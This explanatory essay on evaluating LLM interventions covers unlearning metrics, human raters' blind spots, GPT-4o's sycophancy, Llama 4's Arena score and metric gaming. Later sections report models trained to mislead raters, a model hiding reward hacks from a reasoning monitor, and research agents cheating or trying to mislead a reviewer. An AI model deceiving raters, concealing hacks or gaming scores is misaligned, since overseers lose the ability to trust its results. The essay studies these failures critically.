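Lee and colleagues then repeated the earlier comparison with 20 metrics. They measured faithfulness on 30 models with the knowledge and 30 without, and robustness on 150 models from eight unlearning methods. The table shows five of the metrics. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, and robustness is the harmonic mean of the quantization and relearning results.

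| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Unlearning depth | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |

Truth ratio's overall score is low almost entirely because of relearning. The harmonic mean stays close to its smallest input, so a relearning score of 0.234 reduces robustness to 0.379 despite the near-perfect result for quantization. Combining that with a faithfulness of 0.947 gives an overall score of 0.542.

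Truth ratio thus distinguishes well between models that learned the facts and models that didn't, but after one round of renewed training it changes very differently in unlearned models than in the reference model. This matters more if a company publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then train the model again, and a score that can't predict the result is a poor guarantee. Faithfulness is more relevant for comparing models that nobody outside the company can modify.

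Wang and colleagues point out that a large change in a metric's score after a relearning test can come from the metric or from the unlearning methods, and that it is difficult to separate the two. Even if a metric accurately measured a model's current behavior, its score could change quickly if the model relearned quickly.

The difference in faithfulness between truth ratio and the new measure, unlearning depth, is small. With 30 models in each group there are 900 pairs, of which truth ratio put about 48 in the wrong order and unlearning depth about 26. A different set of 60 models could easily reverse their order. ROUGE-L was clearly worse, with about 250 pairs wrong.

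### A formula that gave full marks to damaged text

Lee and colleagues changed the robustness formulas because the earlier ones penalized only signs of returning knowledge. For quantization, the earlier score was the metric's value before the change divided by its value after, with a maximum of 1. Quantization can also damage a model's writing, which lowers ROUGE-L whatever the model knows. The earlier formula treated any such drop as perfect stability. The new one is:

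Quantization score = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

These invented ROUGE-L values show the difference.

| Before | After | Earlier formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the score has halved because the text got worse, but the earlier formula still gives the maximum score. Lee and colleagues made the same kind of correction for relearning, so a model that recovers more slowly than the reference model also gets a lower score.

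For ROUGE-L, the correction made little visible difference under quantization: the score was 0.93 in the earlier study and 0.934 in the later one. This is only a rough comparison because the two studies used different pools of unlearned models. The new formula is also more lenient when a score rises, as the first row shows, which may partly explain why the plain probability of the correct answer went from 0.60 to 0.924. Robustness scores from the two studies are therefore not interchangeable.

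### Small models, invented authors and a missing reference

The evidence for these rankings is narrow. Dorna et al. and Lee et al. both compared metrics on a 1-billion-parameter model and the same 20 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can be certain where the model learned about them, but each fact comes from a short, recent round of training and has few connections to anything else the model knows. A real fact may appear in thousands of documents, and a model may be able to infer it from related facts even after the original passage has lost its influence.

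*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the same two criteria to 13 metrics on a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images as well as text, and got a different ranking. ROUGE-L had higher faithfulness than truth ratio (0.870 to 0.814), while truth ratio scored 0.992 under relearning. BLEU, a word-overlap metric that seems to share most of ROUGE-L's weaknesses, had the best overall score, 0.950. Chen and colleagues caution that overlap metrics may depend on how closely a model's wording follows the reference answers. A metric's rank on TOFU is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on other data.

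In all three text-only comparisons, extraction strength was the most reliable of the metrics that don't use the model's internals, although all three comparisons used TOFU.

The unlearning depth score ranked first in a comparison run by its own designers. It covers short factual phrases, not long passages or chains of reasoning. Because each ratio is capped at 1, the score can't distinguish a model that matches the reference from one that has been damaged far beyond it, so evaluators still have to test the model's general abilities.

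The most serious problem is that the full procedure requires a model retrained without the forget set, which unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. Lee and colleagues tried leaving out this reference model and averaging the drops caused by the unlearned model's activations. This ranked the 150 models almost identically to the full procedure (Spearman correlation 0.994), so a developer can still use it to compare methods. But without the reference model, no fixed score marks complete removal, so a developer cannot tell from a single result whether a model has reached it.

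### What to ask people and what to ask controlled models

People are still needed to judge the replies themselves. In *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, three annotators labeled replies from before and after unlearning as safe, unsafe or borderline. They agreed well on which replies were safe and which were unsafe, with a kappa of 0.77. By their labels, unlearning had reduced the rate of harmful replies by 36 percentage points. They also found 12 replies that refused the request but gave away part of the harmful information, and neither of the study's automatic metrics detected these replies. One of the metrics, the safety classifier LlamaGuard, missed 49% of the unsafe replies overall. It missed 74% of those from unlearned models, whose leaks were subtler, so without the human labels the unlearning would have looked more effective than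 it was.

People can also check the automatic scores that researchers use to measure whether a model stays silent about facts it was meant to forget. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a small model classified answers as agreeing with the reference, contradicting it or doing neither. Evaluators read 50 answers in each language and judged whether the classifications were correct. The evaluators for languages other than English were native speakers. Such a check can show that a score correctly identifies leaks in the answers, but not that the facts are gone from the model.

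Each claim therefore needs a different test. People can judge whether replies are sensible, harmless to read and free of the forgotten fact, if they know what it is. Testing whether the model resists questioning takes many rewordings of the question, and an LLM judge can score the replies once people have checked its decisions. Testing whether the fact was removed requires models whose training history is known. A developer who can't afford to retrain a reference model can still report, as evidence of resistance, how many rewordings and how much further training failed to bring the fact back, but this doesn't prove that the fact was removed.

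## How far human judgment can serve as the standard

When a metric and a human rater disagree, researchers usually conclude that the metric is wrong. *Testing the Testers* (2025), a study of platforms that test voice assistants, argues for this approach. Its researchers treat human judgment as the criterion standard, recruit ten people per simulation, and use the gap between human consensus and an automatic score to find where the score is too high or too low.

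This use of human ratings depends on four premises:

- Raters can perceive the qualities that matter.
- They agree with each other well enough.
- Their answers don't hinge on how researchers word the question or whom they recruit.
- Irrelevant features of a text don't sway them.

If one of these assumptions fails, a metric that disagrees with people could be right. Much of the evidence against them comes from two studies published in 2023 and 2024. Both used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so the models' error rates are out of date, but the raters' habits have probably changed less.

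### What raters notice and what they miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check 900 texts for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, refusal and false statements. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four models and from human writers. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. Six kinds of error lowered the overall score, and the four that did not were the rarest, so a single rating without set criteria still reflected most of the common errors.

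False statements lowered the score much less than refusals did, and crowdworkers missed most of them. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues checked some of the texts themselves and found factual errors in 20.3% of ordinary model outputs, while crowdworkers reported errors in 4.3%. The researchers had told crowdworkers to look facts up, but that takes time, and the pay was a fixed amount per pair of texts.

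The way the study combined ratings may also have hidden errors. Four people checked each text, and the most common answer counted. If each person has a 30% chance of noticing a particular error, at least one of the four will notice it 76% of the time, but three or more will do so only 8% of the time. (A two–two split, which happens 26% of the time, counted as half an error.)

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can make wrong answers harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically train one model to predict people's ratings, then train another to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages and gave them three minutes per answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters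 didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgments.

The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
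| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but afterward their wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, such as economic statistics. Their faulty programs became harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup probably caused much of this. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, and by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer. The model that scored the answers never saw the passage. The trained model could therefore learn to sound right while having little chance to learn to answer correctly. When Chandna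 and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

The critics then repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with full passages, a newer model and some other changes, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to what guessing would give. Wen and colleagues respond in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say cutting off text is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check it. The critics would be somewhat surprised if cut-off text explained most of the programming result.

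Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it does not undermine the narrower finding that raters, with the passage in front of them, approved one set of wrong answers far more often than another.

The same study also supports human judgment, because three to five readers with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. People can evidently detect such errors if they have the source and enough time. More time doesn't help them judge a property that can't be seen in the text, such as whether unlearning has removed a fact or only suppressed it.

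### Raters who agree on the same mistake

Hosking and colleagues had extra people rate 200 pairs of texts and used AC1, a coefficient that stays high when most items get the same rating, to measure agreement. They call the agreement good, with values ranging from 0.64 for false statements to 0.94 for refusals.

But two people who each flagged 16% of texts at random would reach an agreement of 0.64, and two who each flagged 3% at random would reach 0.94. Much of this agreement could therefore be due to chance. After the study combined its ratings, about 6% of texts counted as containing false statements and 2% as refusals, though individual raters may have flagged more. In steering research, too, raters agreed only moderately in AxBench and in the concept ratings collected by Xenos and colleagues.

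Even high agreement between raters wouldn't show that their judgments are correct, because raters can make the same mistakes. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between raters' verdicts, but only 0.49 between their verdicts and whether the program worked. A crude automatic check, whether the program passed the two simplest tests, correlated with the verdicts at 0.59. In a pilot study, raters had typically tried two or three simple tests per program. Raters who use the same shortcut miss the same bugs, and averaging the verdicts of more such raters doesn't correct the error.

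*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, recommends giving raters clear guidelines and asking for their reasons. Reasons would expose this kind of shared error, since a researcher could see that everyone who approved a program had tested it only on small numbers. They would also help researchers separate mistakes from differences in taste. Two people who disagree about whether an answer is too long may both be right about what they want, and a study can report that disagreement instead of treating it as noise.

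### The wording of the question and the choice of raters

The crowdworkers who checked for errors also gave an overall score at the end, so Hosking and colleagues could compare these scores with those from people who had never seen the list of errors.

| Source of the texts | Overall score only | Overall score after checking for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
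| Human writers | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

Falcon leads in the first column and MPT in the second, while the human writers drop from third place to last. The gaps are small and the paper gives no intervals for them, so chance may explain some of the changes. But Falcon's fall makes sense, because its texts went off topic 6.9% of the time, compared with 2.2% for MPT, and people who have just looked for such faults are likely to give them more weight. Scores from people who had checked for errors also correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error.

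Researchers can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by asking exactly the same question about the original and the changed model. A question that draws attention to errors will still lead raters to favor an intervention that reduces errors over one that makes the prose livelier. The wording has to match the decision the study is meant to inform.

Human judgments may also depend on who is recruited. Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible raters had produced their result, and found that between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs. This is good evidence that the effect was widespread among the people they hired. But the raters who judged answers were all native English speakers with experience in reading and question-answering, and those who judged programs were all students who knew Python. *Bridging the Gap* warns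 that even different groups of experts may disagree.

### Confident style

Raters ignore only some of the things they are supposed to ignore. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included replies that the same model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant and didn't report extra repetition or bad formatting. However, they also marked them as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression seems to have affected their judgment of factuality.

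Confidence had a larger effect. In their second experiment, which used 1,500 texts, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. These instructions are a prompting intervention, so the results show what can happen when people evaluate one. The table gives the share of texts with factual errors, excluding refusals.

| Style | According to crowdworkers | According to Hosking and colleagues |
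|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors half as often when the models were made to sound authoritative, and two thirds more often when the models were made to sound cautious. The more careful ratings showed the error rate rising with the authoritative style and falling with the cautious one, so anyone relying on the crowdworkers to reduce errors would have picked the wrong intervention.

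The careful ratings cover few texts, so the differences between styles could be due to chance. The percentages fit 6 errors in 48 cautious texts, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 authoritative ones. The gap between the two groups of raters is much harder to explain by chance, since the 95% interval for the authoritative texts runs from about 15% to 37%. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased, and note that the cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

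They suggest remedying this with trained and well-motivated raters, or with several raters and a careful method of combining their answers. Bonuses alone may not be enough, because Wen and colleagues paid double for a correct judgment about an answer and their raters still made many mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, it had to choose between two kinds of human judgment about the changed model, and it chose badly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One of the changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

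Before the launch, the automatic tests generally looked good. A small group of users tried the update, and their ratings and behavior suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers, employees who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users. The testers hadn't explicitly called the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy.

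The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It said launching had been "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The user trial measured whether a reply pleased someone at the time. It may have measured that correctly, since people often enjoy agreement. But this approval doesn't show whether the reply was good for the user, or whether the user would still like the model a month later.

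Careful rating would have required giving people a definite question, such as whether a reply endorses a plan that a sensible friend would advise against, and enough time to answer it. Raters could have compared the old and new models on a few hundred prompts, though someone would first have had to think of the question.

An experienced tester in open conversation can notice a fault that nobody has listed, but expert judgment is also vague and hard to calibrate. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine, so the episode doesn't establish how far to trust such a warning. It does suggest that developers should find out what is bothering the testers and turn it into a question for careful raters. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and let qualitative concerns block a launch even when user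 trials look good.

### Votes for a model that nobody could download

Quick approval also determines rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta had released.

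Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons. It ranked second, or fifth after Arena adjusted statistically for features such as length and formatting. The released version entered the ranking at around 32nd.

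Meta included the word "Experimental" in the entry's name, and the site's rules didn't specifically forbid customized models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* reproduces a statement in which Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

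The votes couldn't support a claim about the released model, even if they were sincere, because they were about a different model. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the experimental version by only three places, while the released model ranked thirty places below it. The rest of the gap could reflect a friendlier tone that the adjustment missed, or better answers. The Decoder also notes that score differences on the leaderboard are often marginal, so a gap of thirty places may reflect a smaller difference in score than it suggests.

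Whether raters' taste for emoticons counts as bias depends on what the ratings are used to show. That taste is relevant if a company wants to know which chatbot people enjoy, but it biases the result if the company claims its model is more capable.

Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the site before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). A developer who tests many variants and publishes the best score will tend to pick one that was lucky as well as good. In *Our response*, Arena estimates this effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. The effect of luck probably does disappear, but new votes won't correct for a style designed to please voters, because the new voters will like it too.

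Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants. If a score appears before a model's public release, the developer must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

### What a human study of an intervention should report

For a study to be credible, researchers need to report whether raters knew which outputs came from the changed model. It is easy to hide the source of each output, but raters can still recognize it when the intervention has a strong effect, for example if the changed model keeps writing stories about carrots. Researchers can ask raters at the end to guess which texts came from the changed model, and report how many guessed right.

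The same kind of rater also has to judge the original model's answers to the same prompts. Wen and colleagues counted only questions that both versions had answered wrongly, so the rise in false approvals they found didn't come from the versions failing on different questions.

The target effect, fluency, relevance and accuracy need separate ratings, preferably from different people if one rating could influence another. Hosking and colleagues let each participant do only one type of rating. They also printed their instructions in full, which lets readers see what the raters thought they were measuring.

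Each output needs several raters, and the paper should report how much they agreed and how their answers were combined. Averaging or majority voting is reasonable for fluency but poor for factual errors, because one rater who has looked something up may be right when the others are wrong. A factual error flagged by even one rater should therefore be checked more closely.

Attention checks show only that raters read the texts. Hosking's crowdworkers gave the lower rating to the reply that answered the wrong request in over 97% of cases, yet they overlooked most factual errors. A better check is to include outputs with known errors and report how many the raters catch, separately for the original and the changed model. If they catch 60% of the errors in one model's texts and 30% in the other's, the raw error counts aren't comparable.

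Results also need confidence intervals that account for both the number of prompts and the number of raters. If raters approve half of 100 outputs, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%, and having four people rate each output doesn't produce 400 independent samples. Even a large difference can be weakly supported when there are few raters. In Wen's programming study, which had ten raters, approval of faulty programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, but a comparison of each rater's overall error rate before and after the model's training gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

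None of this is very expensive at a modest scale. Hosking and colleagues paid people £0.60 to check a pair of texts for errors, which came to more than £13 an hour for the typical participant. At that rate, having four people check each of 300 outputs would cost £360, before the recruitment platform's fees.

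## What happens when a metric becomes the target

A metric can agree well with human raters until researchers start using it to decide what to keep. If they try many steering settings and report the one with the highest judge score, that setting usually scores highest partly because it is better and partly because the judge overrates it.

Metric gaming is a rise in a metric that comes from exploiting its errors. It can happen unintentionally, because anyone who always keeps the highest score will tend to keep the errors that raise scores. For instance, someone who used the formula that gave full marks for damaged text to search for robust unlearning metrics would have favored metrics that drop when text is damaged.

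### Selecting, tuning and training

A search puts more pressure on a metric the more alternatives it covers and the further it can move from ordinary text. Choosing among finished methods applies the least pressure, since even a large comparison like SteerScope has only 23 candidates.

Tuning a setting can mean using the metric to choose among many candidates. Trying 14 strengths at each of a model's 26 layers gives 364 candidates for a single concept, and the strongest settings may produce text unlike anything in the sample on which researchers validated the metric.

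Training a model on the score can change its output more than other ways of optimizing for the score, because the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters toward whatever scored higher. It can learn to write text that the original model would almost never have produced.

*AxBench* includes a simple safeguard for tuning steering strength. For each concept, it draws ten instructions and generates answers at every strength. It chooses the best strength using half of the instructions and reports that strength's score on the other half.

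Without this split, luck would inflate the result. Suppose 14 strengths are equally good, and each average score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest of the 14 scores will then be about 0.34 points too high on average. This upward error disappears when the chosen strength is scored on the unused instructions. However, the same judge scores both halves, so if it overrates long answers, a strength that lengthens answers will do well on both.

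### The best of 100 candidates

Suppose a metric M and true quality Q are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The expected quality of a candidate with metric score m is:

E(Q | M = m) = ρ × m

With 100 candidates, the highest metric score is about 2.5 on average. If the metric's correlation with quality is 0.6, the top-scoring candidate's expected quality is 0.6 × 2.5, or 1.5. With a perfect metric, it would be about 2.5.

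| Candidates | Winner's average metric score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

A larger search still finds better candidates, but the gap between score and quality widens. Selecting by an imperfect metric is worthwhile under these assumptions, because the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has less than a 5% chance of being below average in quality. However, it would be a mistake to treat that candidate's score as an estimate of its quality.

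The gap is easier to understand if we treat the metric as quality plus an independent error. For a correlation of 0.6, the errors must have a standard deviation about 1.3 times that of quality. The winner's score is then 4.2 standard deviations of quality above average, of which 1.5 is quality and 2.7 is error. The errors average zero across all candidates, but the search tends to pick a candidate with a positive error.

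Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but real metrics may make them more often. For example, a text that repeats one phrase can get a far better perplexity than its quality warrants. Suppose a metric measures quality perfectly for 99% of candidates but adds 10 standard deviations to the score of the other 1%, whatever their quality. Its correlation with quality is about 0.71, higher than in the first example. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an expected quality of 1.4, but the highest-scoring of 100 has only 1.1. With 100 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the error, and a candidate with the error almost always scores highest.

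A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If a metric's errors are heavy-tailed and unlimited in size, while quality is normally distributed, the highest score in a large enough search will usually come from a huge error. As the number of candidates grows, the expected quality of the highest-scoring one falls back toward the average, and the gain from selection disappears.

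A change in how the metric relates to quality can do more harm. The formula uses the correlation among the candidates in the search, which may differ from the correlation among the outputs used to validate the metric. If stronger steering replaces garbled text with repetition, the correlation between perplexity-based scores and quality could fall from 0.6 to zero, and selecting by the metric would not improve expected quality. At −0.6, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates would have an expected quality 1.5 standard deviations below average.

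### Two older cases

In an experiment with chatbots, fairly mild pressure raised automatic scores without improving human ratings. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues, 2024) studied replies based on a given Wikipedia passage. A good reply must be supported by the passage (attribution) and fit the conversation (specificity).

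They measured attribution with a classifier that estimates whether the passage implies the reply. They measured specificity as the probability that another model, DialoGPT, assigns to the reply as the next turn in the conversation. Either score alone is easy to game, because copying the passage maximizes attribution and ignoring it can produce high specificity. They therefore combined the two in a harmonic mean.

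The system, based on the small language model T5, first wrote a plan for each reply. The plan was a list of keywords, a set of structural features such as how closely to follow the passage, or both. A second model then edited the plan up to nine times before T5 wrote the reply. This second model had learned to distinguish the plans for replies that scored in the top 30% on the combined metrics from the plans for replies in the bottom 30%, and its edits made each plan more like the high-scoring ones.

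Three people rated each reply for 100 examples. The table shows the harmonic mean of attribution and specificity. The automatic and human columns use different scales, so only the changes within each pair are comparable.

| Type of plan | Automatic, no edits | Automatic, nine edits | Human, no edits | Human, nine edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.455 | 0.479 | 0.822 | 0.811 |
| Structural features | 0.466 | 0.490 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
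| Both | 0.456 | 0.481 | 0.792 | 0.776 |

Editing raised the automatic score for every type of plan, but the human score fell for two types and stayed the same for one. The drops are too small to show that editing made the replies worse, because the individual human ratings had standard errors of about 0.02. The study does show that people saw no overall improvement to match the rise in the automatic score.

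Chawla and colleagues noticed that edited replies tended to be shorter and blander. One reply about iguanas became "yes they can range in length including their tail," which no longer names the animal. They suggest that this made the specificity scores misleading, because DialoGPT gives short, bland phrases a higher probability.

Their published scores suggest that the gains came more from attribution than from specificity. Automatic specificity rose by only 0.008 with keyword plans and fell with the other two types, while automatic attribution rose with all three, by as much as 0.26 for structural plans. Human ratings of attribution improved only with structural plans (from 0.83 to 0.87), and human ratings of specificity for those plans fell from 0.75 to 0.72. Blandness may still have kept the automatic specificity scores from falling further.

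The metrics were flawed even before anyone optimized for them. The human-written replies in the dataset had a combined automatic score of 0.231, lower than any trained system in the comparison, so a system could improve its score by writing replies that were less like a person's.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to train a model to write summaries. The reward came from a second model that predicted which of two summaries people would prefer. A little of this training made people like the summaries more. With further training, the predicted preference kept rising while actual preference fell, until the predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices.

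"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" compares ROUGE with a reward model trained on human preferences by generating many summaries of each text and keeping the one with the highest score. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a lower quality, than selecting by the reward model. The better metric allowed more optimization before quality suffered, but it still had a limit.

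These experiments used models that are now old, but newer scorers have the same weakness. LLM judges have given high scores to uninformative replies.

### A penalty for shortcuts in written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can search this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Counting mentions of shortcuts takes much less work than inspecting every solution, but it works only if the shortcuts appear in the written reasoning.

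Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

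These percentages measure different things, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted hacking-related terms would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

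In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though it doesn't explain why hacking itself increased. The effect could also differ in size in a full-scale model. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

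### AI agents that search for training methods

AI agents can try far more interventions than human researchers can, so it is more important to test the best ones on something the agents didn't optimize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten unwanted behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

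Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, ran each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and saw the scores of one another's methods on a leaderboard. For each benchmark, the researchers computed how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

Fraction closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. The researchers set the mean to zero if any benchmark failed to improve, so the agents couldn't win by raising one score and neglecting the others. For compliance with harmful requests, for instance, a method had to work against role-playing, rewording and nonsense text added to the request.

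The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. A separate monitor checked their code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or text from a more powerful model.

The researchers checked the results in three ways:

- They tested the methods on a further benchmark for each behavior, which they had hidden from the agents.
- They applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.
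- They used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke the behavior and a judge rates the worst thing the tested model does.

The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviors. For the other two checks, the researchers chose the leading method with the best score on the hidden benchmark. Nobody used the Petri results to select methods. The chosen methods also did better than the untrained model in almost all the Petri tests, and the improvements carried over to the larger models.

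The gains therefore came from more than exploiting quirks in the original benchmarks. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, which suggests that requiring several scores to improve at once helped.

The size of the gains is less certain. Each reported score is the best of about 150 methods per behavior, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection biases it upward. If all 150 were equally good and each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the top score would be about five points too high. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%. But the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, so the comparison partly shows the value of repeated attempts.

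A further experiment shows that the benchmark score and Petri can disagree. The researchers repeated the search for two behaviors but let agents train only methods that an LLM judge considered sufficiently surprising. For sycophancy, the new search's winning method scored higher on the benchmark than the ordinary search's winner but did worse on Petri, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model. For power seeking, the two winners had about equal benchmark scores, but the new one did much better on Petri. Someone choosing by benchmark score would have picked the method that did worse on Petri for sycophancy and had no reason to prefer either for power seeking.

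### Side effects that passed the check

Chen and colleagues also checked general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 instruction-following prompts, a trained model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass.

The winning methods for all ten behaviors scored lower on instruction following. For five of them, the loss was between 9.5 and 12 points. Each loss could be due to chance on its own. But if gains and losses were equally likely and the results were independent, all ten would be losses only about once in a thousand times. The results were not fully independent, because some of the runs started from the same model, but the pattern still suggests a real side effect.

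A pass-or-fail check also does not penalize a search for damage below the threshold. If some methods reduce the unwanted behavior by making the model less responsive to instructions, the agents can keep using those methods as long as the damage is too small to fail the check. More test prompts would allow a stricter threshold, and including the size of the damage in the score would discourage smaller amounts too.

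The agents sometimes broke the rules deliberately. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Other cases involved imitating a benchmark's format in the training data or trying to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. These figures cover only the cheating the monitor could detect, and the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

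### Held-out metrics, other judges and new human ratings

A held-out metric, one not used in the optimization, can reveal gains that depend on the quirks of a particular test, but it can't show that an intervention works on problems the metric doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the ones the agents optimized. A model that stops lying under pressure, for example, may still lie when instructed to. Success on the hidden benchmark is therefore good evidence about one form of deception but weak evidence about deception in general.

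A held-out metric also loses its independence once researchers use it to improve their methods. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, this time with Petri scores as the target. The resulting model reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests, which ruled out two ways of gaming the audit. But Petri could no longer provide the independent evidence it had in the main experiment, so the researchers would need a new test.

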